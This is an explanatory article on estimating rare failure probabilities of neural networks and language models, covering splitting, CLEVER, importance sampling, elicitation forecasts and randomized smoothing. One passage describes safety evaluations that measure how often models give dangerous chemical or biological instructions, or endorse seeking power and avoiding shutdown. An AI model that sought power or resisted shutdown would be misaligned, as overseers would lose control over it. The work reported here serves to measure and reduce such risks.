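If a network fails on a share p of a region, plain random sampling needs about 1/p draws to find one failure, and about 100/p to estimate p with a typical error of 10%. For a share of one in 10 billion, the first failure takes 10 billion draws and the estimate takes a trillion. Until sampling finds a failure, the zero-failures bound gives an upper limit on the share but no estimate of it. Rare-event estimation, the branch of statistics that deals with such small probabilities, uses information that plain sampling ignores, such as how close each sample came to failing.

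### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues estimate failure shares with adaptive multi-level splitting, which builds on a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951 for particle transmission. It writes a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. Let L1, L2 and so on be a falling series of margins that ends at 0. A failing input has a margin of 0 or less, so it lies below every one of these levels, and the failure share is

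F = P(m ≤ L1) × P(m ≤ L2, given m ≤ L1) × … × P(m ≤ 0, given m ≤ the level before)

With ten factors of 0.1 each, F is 0.1^10, or one in 10 billion. A few thousand samples are enough to measure a probability of 0.1. The difficulty is that the samples for each later factor must come from the part of the region that already lies below the previous level. The algorithm gets them as follows:

1. It draws N random points from the region and computes their margins.
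2. It keeps the tenth of the points with the smallest margins. The largest margin among them becomes the level L1, and the first factor is 0.1.
3. It copies the surviving points at random until there are N again.
4. It moves each copy by a random walk of M small steps, and rejects any step that leaves the region or raises the margin above L1. The copies spread out over the part of the region below L1.
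5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the new points and multiplies the factors. Once at least a tenth of the points fail, the level is 0, and the share of failing points is the last factor.

(Step 4 assumes uniform disturbances. For other distributions, the walk also rejects some of the steps towards less likely points.)

For network B at radius 0.76, the levels would be about 0.66, 0.195, 0.048 and 0.0015. Of the points below the last level, 86.6% fail. The estimate is therefore 0.1^4 × 0.866, or 0.0000866, which equals the exact failure share.

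The savings are large when failures are much rarer. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, ten levels need nine rounds of random walks, or about 90 million runs of the network. If the walks worked perfectly, each factor would have a typical error of 3%, and their product about 9.5%. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 trillion runs for the same precision.

If the region contains no failures, the level never reaches 0 and the algorithm would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a floor, P_min. The running product can only shrink, so once it drops below P_min, the algorithm stops and returns 0.

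### Tests against billions of plain samples

The first test used the collision-detection network, on which plain sampling had missed eight of the 172 violated properties. Splitting found violations of all 172 and returned 0 for the properties that the network satisfies.

Webb and colleagues then moved to larger networks and to disturbances measured in L∞. The times are for one estimate.

| Task | Network | Plain samples | Plain sampling | Splitting |
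|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision detection, 6 inputs | one layer of 19 ReLUs, plus simpler layers | 10 billion | 3 min | 3 s |
| MNIST and CIFAR-10 | two hidden layers of 256 units | 5 billion | 20 min | a few minutes |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet, 2 million parameters | 5 million | about 1 hour | 5–15 min |

On the image tasks, splitting and plain sampling gave estimates that agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare the two. The image tasks needed longer walks than the collision network. On MNIST, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 needed more steps, with about four times as many input values per image.

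These comparisons barely test the smallest estimates. Five million samples can hardly measure a failure share below one in a million, so nobody knows how accurate the DenseNet estimates are below that point. Webb and colleagues checked for bias on the collision network using only properties with a failure share above about one in 3 million. The DenseNet was also so large that they used only 300 points at a time. Even with perfect walks, an estimate of one in 10 billion would then have a typical error of about 55%, which is still small enough to distinguish it from one in a billion.

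Another experiment followed an MNIST network through certified training for a radius of 0.1. Ordinary training had already made it mostly robust at that radius. During certified training, its failure share fell at radius 0.2, but at 0.3 it began to rise after about 20 rounds. The certification method ran out of memory at 0.2 and 0.3, so it could not have revealed these changes.

### What a result of zero means

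Splitting gives an unbiased estimate, one that is right on average over many repetitions, only if the points at each level are perfect random samples from the part of the region below it and the distribution of margins has no jumps. In practice, the walks start from copies of a few survivors. If the walks are short, the copies stay close together, and the next factor describes the area around the survivors instead of everything below the level. Longer walks reduce this bias but require more runs of the network. Webb and colleagues found that keeping a tenth of the points at each level gave less bias than keeping a quarter or a half.

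An isolated pocket of failures is a more serious problem. Suppose the margin falls gently towards one side of a region but never drops below 0.1 there. The only failures are in a sharp dip on the other side, which fills a millionth of the region. The 10,000 starting points have a 1% chance of hitting the dip. If they miss it, the survivors gather on the gentle side, and the walks cannot leave because every way out passes through points where the margin is above the current level. The levels fall slowly towards 0.1, the product drops below P_min, and the algorithm returns 0. The true share of failures is one in a million, and plain sampling would find the dip within a few million draws.

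A result of 0 therefore means either that the failure share is below P_min or that the walks did not find the failures. In the MNIST training experiment, P_min was e^−250, or about 10^−109, but a result of 0 does not prove that the failure share was below that. Unlike the zero-failures bound, it also has no stated probability of error δ. Repeating the run is only a partial check, because every run may miss the same pocket of failures. The method works when the margin shrinks as the walks approach the failures, and the good results on the collision network suggest that this happened there. The networks in SoundnessBench, which have planted wrong answers, would be a harder test.

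### CLEVER, an extrapolation that came out too high

Splitting gives a positive share only after it has reached real failures. Other methods measure ordinary samples and extrapolate to values that no sample reached. An early and much-criticised example is CLEVER, a score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* for networks too large to verify. It estimates a lower limit on the critical radius.

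The starting point is the theorem behind the certifier that Murray tested, which uses the Lipschitz constant L of the margin. Solved for the radius, it reads

r*(x) ≥ m(x) / L.

For the three tiny networks and the L∞ distance, L is 2 for A and B and 1 for C. The formula gives 0.75, 0.75 and 0.8, which are the exact critical radii. For a large network nobody knows L, the steepest slope of the margin anywhere near the input. CLEVER estimates it in three steps:

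1. It computes the slope at 1,024 random points around the input and records the largest value. It does this 500 times.
2. It fits a curve to the 500 maxima. According to extreme value theory, the largest of many independent measurements can follow only three types of distribution in the long run. Slopes in a ReLU network cannot grow without limit, so Weng and colleagues chose the type that has an upper end.
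3. It takes the upper end of the fitted curve as L and divides the margin by it.

For nearly all images, a statistical test found no conflict between the maxima and the chosen type of curve. But some of the scores were too high to be lower limits, because an attack had succeeded at a smaller distance. On Inception-v3, a large ImageNet classifier, this happened with the L2 score for 15% to 25% of the images, depending on which wrong class the attack aimed for. On two other ImageNet networks it happened for at most 4% of the images, and with the L∞ score it happened for none. The scores were worse on one small CIFAR-10 network, where attacks aimed at the second most likely class succeeded at an average L2 distance of 0.262, while the average score was 0.599.

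Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, showed that CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. Rounding each input to one of 255 levels before it enters any fragile network barely changes the network's behavior and leaves it fragile. But the output now changes only when an input jumps from one level to the next, so every sampled slope is zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible score.

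To meet the objection that the theorem does not apply to a function with jumps, Goodfellow replaces each jump with a very narrow, steep ramp, which satisfies the theorem. If one random point in a million lands on a ramp, CLEVER's 512,000 points all miss the ramps about 60% of the time. He adds that rounding makes every function on a digital computer move in small jumps, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this makes the score wrong. Because CLEVER only estimates a bound, he argues, its score is not guaranteed to be one.

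A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), replies that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing slopes, and that its many random sample points are likely to reach beyond a small flat area. It accepts that a layer whose output changes in steps needs separate treatment. These arguments address flat areas that arise by accident better than those created deliberately.

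CLEVER depends on the assumption that the steepest slopes continue the pattern of the sampled ones. The statistical test cannot confirm this, because it compares the curve only with the sampled slopes.

### Rare outputs of language models

The problem is harder for language models. They process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a token can't be changed by a very small amount. There are also too many possible inputs to list. With a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, the number of possible 20-token texts has 94 digits.

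Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in a setting where they could check the estimates. They used three small language models with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random text, such as strings of English words or fragments of program code. The rare event was that the model ranked one particular token as the most likely continuation. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random texts for each kind of text and picked 256 tokens that ranked first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs, in which plain sampling would usually not produce the event even once.

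Two of their four methods use importance sampling, which draws samples from places where failures are likely and then corrects for having done so. If p is the original distribution and q the new one, the failure share is

F = average over samples from q of (1 if the sample fails, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x).

For network B at radius 0.76, an analyst could sample only the corner where both inputs lie between 0.66 and 0.76. About 2% of these samples fail. The corner makes up 0.433% of the region, so the analyst weights each failure by 0.00433, and the estimate is again 0.0000866. With 10,000 samples, the analyst sees about 200 failures, instead of perhaps one when sampling the whole region.

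The correction works only if q covers all the failures. If network B had also failed in the opposite corner, the estimate would have missed those failures, with no sign that anything was wrong. Webb and colleagues rejected importance sampling for images because it works poorly with many inputs. When the inputs are independent, the weight p(x)/q(x) is a product of one ratio per input, and ratios of 1.01 for all 784 pixels multiply to about 2,400. A few samples can then dominate the estimate.

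The simpler of Wu and Hilton's two versions raises the probability of tokens that favor the rare output, treating each position separately. The other changes a text one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that produce the output only together. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones. Both have to find texts that trigger the rare output, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can find an input with a given code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

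Their other two methods study activations, the numbers inside the model shortly before its output, instead of searching for triggering texts. The more successful one splits each activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. Suppose a token gets the highest score only if both parts have unusual values, each occurring once in 10,000 samples. The original set contains about six or seven samples with each value but probably none with both, and the recombined set gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This is correct if the two parts are independent. If the unusual values always occur together, the true probability is one in 10,000, and if they never do, it is zero.

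The fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It was hardly better than giving the same best guess for every token. Recombination beat it, and both importance sampling methods beat recombination.

### Why the ranking of methods changed

That ranking depends on how error is measured. Wu and Hilton used a measure based on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Because many methods returned zeros, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Someone with a real model would not know any of these probabilities.

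In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test without this adjustment, using a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. Importance sampling often found no triggering text for the rarest tokens, so it returned zero. Recombination never returned zero, but its estimates were usually too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

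They also moved splitting from the input to the activations, where small steps are possible. Their method fits a distribution to the activations of random texts, then runs splitting on that distribution to raise the target token's score relative to the highest-scoring other token. When the error measure penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When the measure penalized underestimates much more, recombination did best, because its errors are mostly overestimates.

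The individual estimates are still rough. The typical spread of the errors across tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. The "true" probabilities are also uncertain, though less so. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion texts, so its "true" probability has a typical error of 48%.

Splitting in activation space loses the best feature of Webb and colleagues' original method, which is that it finds real inputs that fail. An activation that makes the rare token win may not correspond to any text. The estimate also depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the samples used to fit it. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates, mainly on texts made of hexadecimal digits, to a fitted distribution with the wrong tail. They warn that their results are not safety guarantees and may not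 carry over to modern models, which are far larger.

Methods that use no samples have so far worked only on much simpler networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies fully connected networks with random weights. According to Parulekar and Liu, its algorithms track the approximate distribution of values from layer to layer and can outperform random sampling, even on some rare events. The algorithms require normally distributed inputs, and no equivalent exists yet for trained language models.

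### Forecasting from the worst queries

Developers often want to know whether a language model that didn't fail on a thousand test queries will fail once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, try to predict this from the test alone.

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine times and a harmful answer the tenth time. Jones and colleagues call the probability of unwanted behaviour for a given query its elicitation probability. This probability is informative even for queries that produced no harmful answers in the test. Small probabilities also add up. If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

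Their forecast uses only the ten queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Each value p becomes a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

and the method draws a straight line through the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst of 100,000 queries. In an invented example, the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the line predicts 10^−2 for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the worst in 100,000.

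The main tests used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team generated 100,000 queries per substance and used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for large sets. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the queries in each sample. The table gives average errors in powers of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve |
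|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50. For the highest elicitation probability, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the 1.7 figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The bell curve's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, and the line's in 34%. Methods such as RoMA rely on a bell curve in the same way, so they may also underestimate rare failures.

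Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful text, because a single run of the model is enough to compute it. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. In another test, the team varied the instructions that set up the model as an assistant and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no sampled instruction had pushed the probability above 50%.

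The forecast assumes that the ten worst queries in the sample already lie on the line that far rarer ones will follow. With only ten points, an unusual sample can change the line's slope considerably. The forecast also assumes that users will send the same kinds of queries as the test contained. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this is false, and they note that attackers adapt their queries to the model. Their largest forecasts covered up to a thousand times as many queries as the sample, whereas going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million.

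### Estimating the chance of a harmful answer to one query

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, which take a lot of computation to measure by sampling full answers. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling to reduce this computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies it to a single fixed query. The method shifts the model's activations in a direction that makes harmful answers more common, samples answers from this unsafe version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. It can use the unsafe version for only the first few tokens and the original model for the rest, to keep the weights moderate. As in the corner of network B, the estimate misses harmful answers that the unsafe version hardly ever gives.

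*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a general framework for such questions, including error analysis, and calls the field "still in its infancy". Its sampling method moves from one whole answer to another, so the model has to generate a great many of them.

The newest proposal closely resembles splitting. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) draw answers only from the original model but pause regularly to compare the unfinished ones. They then generate more continuations of the beginnings that seem most likely to end in the rare event. If the model continues a beginning ten times, each continuation must count for only a tenth, or the estimate would be too high. They report more efficient and more reliable estimates than plain sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.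 The gain depends on early signs of trouble, because the method has no basis for choosing which answers to continue if a harmful one reads exactly like a harmless one until its last sentence.

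## Does a small share of failing inputs protect against an attacker?

Rare-event methods can measure failure shares far below one in a billion. A share that small means a random disturbance is very unlikely to cause a failure, but an attacker does not choose disturbances at random. The failure share and the distance to the nearest failure can rank networks in opposite orders, as they did for networks B and C, so it matters which of the two limits an attacker.

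### The worst-case view and the probabilistic view

Baluta and colleagues raise the worst-case objection to their own measure. An adversary "would exploit the weakest link", so the critical radius may be the only number that matters. On this view, two networks with the same critical radius are equally exposed, even if one has a million times as many failures as the other. Webb and colleagues accept this for an "explicit and effective adversary".

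Mangal, Aditya Nori and Alessandro Orso argue that when nobody is attacking, some nearby inputs are much likelier than others, and a failure on a very unlikely one can be acceptable. They grant that robustness to every nearby input "might make sense under certain threat models". Their probabilistic definition of robustness applies to random pairs of similar inputs from the distribution that the network will meet. With a stated probability, the two outputs must differ by at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. They proposed this definition without testing it on any network.

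Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) attribute much of this loss to a few rare perturbations, so they ask for robustness "to most rather than to all perturbations". *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates this position.

Baluta and colleagues also reply that, for large networks, the failure share is much easier to estimate than the critical radius. That is a good reason to measure the failure share, but it doesn't show that a small share stops an attacker from finding failing inputs.

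### Why random steps miss a nearby failure

Suppose that a flat boundary separates correct answers from wrong ones, at an L2 distance r from the input. A random step of length ε crosses the boundary only if it moves more than r in the boundary's direction. With n inputs, a random step has n independent directions to go in, and it typically moves only ε/√n in any one of them. For large n this movement follows a bell curve, so

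probability of crossing ≈ Φ(−r√n/ε),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, gives a value below z. Almost all the volume of a ball with many dimensions lies just beneath its surface. The formula therefore also gives the failure share for uniform disturbances within an L2 radius of ε.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input numbers, so √n is 388. If r is 0.02ε, the probability is Φ(−7.76), or about 4 in 10^15. The table also gives the failure share for smaller inputs. The values for two input numbers are exact areas of a disc.

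| Number of inputs | Boundary at 0.02ε | Boundary at 0.1ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48.7% | 43.6% |
| 784 (MNIST) | 28.8% | 0.3% |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 13.4% | 1 in 70 million |
| 150,528 (224 × 224 colour image) | 4 in 10^15 | below 1 in 10^300 |

Random sampling at a million images per second would take more than seven years on average to find a failure at one fiftieth of the radius. But an attacker who can compute the gradient needs only one step, because the gradient points straight at a flat boundary.

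The same formula shows that a sampling test reveals little about how close the nearest failure is. With a flat boundary, the failure share reaches 0.1% when r is 3.09ε/√n, which is 0.8% of ε for the large image. Adversarial hardness with a threshold of 0.1% would then be about 125 times the critical radius, so an image of this size with a hardness of 1 could still have a failure at a distance of 0.008. If boundaries are nearly flat, hardness and L2 attack distances should rise and fall together, which may help explain the strong correlations that Baluta and colleagues found.

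### Errors in noise as a sign of nearby failures

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used this geometry in reverse, to predict the distance of the nearest failure from a network's error rate. They added bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every input number. If the network gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong and the boundary is flat, the nearest failure lies at the distance

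d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 gives d = 0.23. With three inputs, a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from the original, so the nearest failure is further away than most of the noise. With the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, and the nearest failure is more than 20 times closer.

Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks behave like this. They used ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and one adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10. For each test image, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest failure. For most images, the distance to the failure it found was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with failures further away than predicted. PGD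 can miss the nearest failure, so the true distances may be shorter.

The prediction is less dependable for a single image. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest such mistake is at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But when any wrong class counted, the attack found a mistake at 0.024.

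A noticeable error rate in noise is therefore a sign that an attacker can probably find a failing input nearby. Measuring accuracy in noise can also expose false claims of robustness. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that had stopped attacks only by making the gradient useless to the attacker, and none of them improved accuracy in noise.

Sampling is much less useful for showing that a network is safe. By the same formula, for the nearest failure to be at distance 5, the error rate in noise with σ = 0.6 would have to be below 1 in 10^15. No practical number of samples could confirm a rate that low.

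### When the boundary is curved

If the boundary is curved, the failure share may be almost useless for estimating the distance to it. A network might fail only in a small ball right beside the input. If the ball's radius is one hundredth of the region's, it fills 10^−1568 of the region around an MNIST image. Even a tiny failure share, if it is above zero, can't rule out failures this close to the input.

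A curved boundary can also keep failures far away. With σ = 0.1 and 3,072 input values, nearly all noisy copies lie between 5.3 and 5.8 from the original. A network whose failures are exactly the points more than 5.71 from the original gets about 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Its nearest failure is about 25 times as far away as the formula for a flat boundary predicts.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality guarantees that, if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a failure, whatever the shape of the failing region. Ford and colleagues found that their networks came close to this limit. However, the limit applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. In the example where failures begin 5.71 from the original, a typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from a failure.

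Ford and colleagues also describe a real network that is an exception to this pattern. Adversarial training had made an MNIST classifier robust to small L∞ changes, apparently by turning each pixel fully black or white, which erases small changes. Its accuracy in noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This noise changes some pixels by much more than the attacks used in training did, so the network's robustness to worst-case changes within a small region did not carry over to random noise outside it.

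### Training against most disturbances

Robey and colleagues tested directly how well a small share of failing inputs protects a network against an attack. Their training method draws random disturbances of each image and lowers the average loss over the worst few. They counted the test images for which a network answers correctly on at least 99% of random disturbances, and attacked the same networks with PGD. The L∞ radius was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST.

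| Data | Training | Undisturbed accuracy | Correct on 99% of disturbances | Correct under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | against PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | against most disturbances | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |
| MNIST | ordinary | 99.37% | 96.66% | 0.01% |
| MNIST | against PGD | 99.16% | 98.34% | 94.45% |
| MNIST | against most disturbances | 99.32% | 98.54% | 26.03% |

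On CIFAR-10, the share of images that pass the 99% test was nine points higher with the new method than with ordinary training, but the attack still succeeded on almost every image. On MNIST, the network trained against PGD and the one trained against most disturbances score almost the same when tested by sampling, but differ by 68 points under attack.

Flat boundaries would explain the CIFAR-10 result. Uniform changes of up to 8/255 have a standard deviation of 0.018 per input number. A flat boundary passes the 99% test if it is at least 2.33 × 0.018 = 0.042 away in L2 distance. An attacker who changes every number by the full 8/255 moves the input an L2 distance of 1.74, about 41 times as far.

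The new method is more accurate than PGD training on undisturbed images, by nearly ten percentage points on CIFAR-10. Robey and colleagues support this with a theorem about two classes whose inputs are normally distributed. If a classifier may fail on a fixed share of disturbances, however small, the loss in accuracy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the number of input dimensions, n, grows. The loss does not vanish if the classifier must withstand every disturbance.

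The smaller loss of accuracy and the lack of protection have the same cause. A classifier that is allowed to fail on 1% of disturbances only has to withstand a movement of about 2.33ε/√n towards the boundary, instead of ε. For the large image, that is 0.6% of ε.

Users can set a stricter standard by tolerating a smaller share of failing inputs. When Robey and colleagues did this, accuracy under attack rose and ordinary accuracy fell. In the larger PRBench comparison, however, adversarial training usually gave better probabilistic scores as well.

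### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to turn a sampled probability into a worst-case radius. They start from any network f and build a second classifier g around it. To classify an input, g adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ many times and returns the class that f chooses most often. If f gives a class with probability p, and p is above one half, no L2 change shorter than

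R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter g's answer.

The proof looks for the worst possible f. When an attacker shifts the input by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and more of the copies may land on failures. How many more depends on where the failures lie. The number grows most if they all lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, and in that case the share of correct answers falls from p to

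Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ).

This stays above one half as long as d is less than R. Any other arrangement of failures leaves at least as many correct answers.

R is the distance that Ford and colleagues calculate for a flat boundary when the error rate is 1 − p. For an ordinary network, R is an approximation that a small pocket of failures beside the input can make badly wrong, but for g it is a guarantee. Such a pocket changes f's answer on very few noisy copies, so it hardly affects the vote.

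Network C fails wherever x1 is at least 0.8. With σ = 0.5, it is correct on 94.5% of noisy copies of the origin, and Φ⁻¹(0.945) is 1.6. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8, which equals C's critical radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the two radii are always equal when the boundary is flat, because smoothing does not move a flat boundary.

Smoothing is the noise-averaging defence for which Baluta and colleagues would choose a network by its failure share instead of its critical radius.

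### What a sampled radius guarantees

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class and 100,000 new ones to find a lower limit on its probability. The limit is wrong with a probability of at most α = 0.001. If all 100,000 copies get the same class, the limit is

p ≥ α^(1/100,000) = 0.999931,

which gives a radius of 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify, even for a network that never fails. A radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 samples, and 5σ takes 24 million.

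Measuring rarer failures reliably would extend the radius. If the failure share were known to be below one in 10 billion, R would be 6.4σ. Cohen and colleagues considered Webb and colleagues' splitting method but did not use it because it seemed to lack a guarantee with a stated probability of error.

The certificate covers only g, so a company that installs f instead to save running time has no guarantee. A real system can only approximate g, because it takes the vote over a limited number of noisy copies, and it has to abstain when the result is too close. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker may still be able to force the system to abstain by moving an image, within the certified radius, to a point where two classes nearly tie.

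Certifying an image takes much longer than classifying it. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds per image on one graphics card, with ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as the base network. At that speed, 50,000 images would take 64 days. They tested 500 ImageNet images, so the percentages below have a typical error of about two points.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
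|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

For a radius of 2, the paper reports 19% and gives σ as 0.5. The value of σ must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.9 at that noise level. All these results date from 2019 and do not reflect newer base networks or faster hardware. At the time, Cohen and colleagues described smoothing as the only certified defence shown to work on full-size ImageNet images. Deterministic verifiers reached their certified accuracies on much smaller images.

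The certified changes are small. An attacker who changes each of the 150,528 numbers by one step on the 0–255 scale moves the input an L2 distance of 1.52, three times the radius in the top row.

### Which measure fits which threat?

A failure share of 4 in 10^15 can be negligible when disturbances are random, but it doesn't protect against an attacker. Suppose a million cars each drive for an hour a day and take 30 images per second. If every disturbance pointed in a random direction, the whole fleet would encounter about one failure every six years. The failure share is the right measure for such disturbances, but an attacker who has a copy of the network and can compute its gradient may reach the same failure in one step. To guard against that attacker, an engineer needs a proven lower bound on the critical radius, or the certified accuracy at the largest change the attacker can make.

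A small share of failing inputs limits an attacker who submits a fresh random disturbance on each try. The probability that at least one of k tries succeeds is at most k times the failure share, so 100 tries against a share of 0.1% have at most a 10% chance of success. This limit no longer applies once the attacker uses the network's responses to choose the next try.

Natural disturbances do not point in random directions either, and a network that is accurate under one kind may be inaccurate under another. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network averaged 80.9% accuracy across a range of common image corruptions, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. But under the most severe change of contrast, the adversarially trained network scored 55.3% and the ordinary one 85.7%. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on very noisy images,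 but only 10% accurate on the same kind of images after JPEG compression, which people can hardly see.

Smoothing works best against an attacker whose changes are small in L2 distance, and its protection then depends on the share of inputs the base network gets wrong under bell-curve noise. It offers little protection against someone who can change a few pixels completely. A sticker that covers 100 pixels of a colour image can change 300 numbers by their full range, which is an L2 distance of about 17, far beyond any radius in the table.

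## Can proof and sampling be combined?

Randomized smoothing already combines proof and sampling, because it uses a theorem to convert a sampled probability into a certified radius. Two short papers proposed combining them to measure the failure share.

Downing and Bultan suggest using a symbolic tool on regions with few or no failures and sampling on the rest. They point to tools that mix random and symbolic testing of ordinary software, but give no algorithm for neural networks. An analyst doesn't know beforehand how common failures are in a region, though a short run of samples would help. If 80 of 1,000 samples fail, the share of failures is roughly 8%, and an exact count may not be worth the effort. If none fail, the analyst can turn to the symbolic tool, though it may run out of time on a large network with rare failures.

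Mangal, Nori and Orso had earlier proposed dividing a single region between the two methods. The algorithm checks their definition of robustness, which requires pairs of similar inputs to have similar outputs:

1. It places two copies of the network side by side, so that one input to the double network is a pair of inputs to the original.
2. It starts from the outputs that violate the property and works backwards with abstract interpretation, a technique that replaces complicated sets with simpler, larger ones. The result is a list of polyhedra (shapes with flat sides) that together contain every violating pair.
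3. It draws pairs from each polyhedron by importance sampling, discards those whose two inputs are too far apart, and estimates the probability of a violation.
4. It adds up the estimates and compares the total with the permitted probability.

Every pair outside the polyhedra provably satisfies the property, so the algorithm draws no samples there. The paper reports no experiments and gives no confidence level for the estimate. With many inputs, step 3 might discard almost every pair, because two points drawn from a wide polyhedron are rarely close together.

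### How much a partial proof saves

Let u be the share of a region that no proof covers. All the failures lie in that part. If N random samples from it contain no failures, the zero-failures bound for the whole region becomes

F ≤ u × ln(1/δ) / N.

Suppose a verifier proves 99.9% of the region safe, so u = 0.001. With δ = 1%, 10,000 clean samples from the whole region rule out failure shares above 0.046%. If those samples all come from the unproven part instead, the limit is a thousand times lower, at 0.000046% of the whole region. Plain sampling would need 10 million clean samples to reach that limit.

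In network B at radius 0.76, x1 + x2 stays below 1.5 whenever either input is below 0.74, so interval arithmetic proves that the network is correct there. The remaining corner measures 0.02 by 0.02, or 0.0173% of the region, and the network fails on half of it. A hundred samples from the corner are enough to estimate the failure share of the whole region, 0.0000866, with a typical error of 10%, whereas plain sampling would need more than a million.

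Importance sampling misses failures in places the analyst did not think to sample. The proof also fixes this weakness, because it rules out failures outside the corner.

Combining proof and sampling depends on proving most of the region safe, which is hard when many inputs vary. Suppose a verifier proves an MNIST network robust within an L∞ radius of 0.09, and the analyst wants the failure share at radius 0.1. The proven box is a tiny fraction of the larger box's volume, so almost every random sample falls outside it. Proving one side of a plane safe can cover much more. In an L2 ball with 784 inputs, a plane at a tenth of the radius from the centre leaves 99.7% of the volume on the centre's side, so proving that side safe leaves little to sample.

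### Samples that only guide the proof

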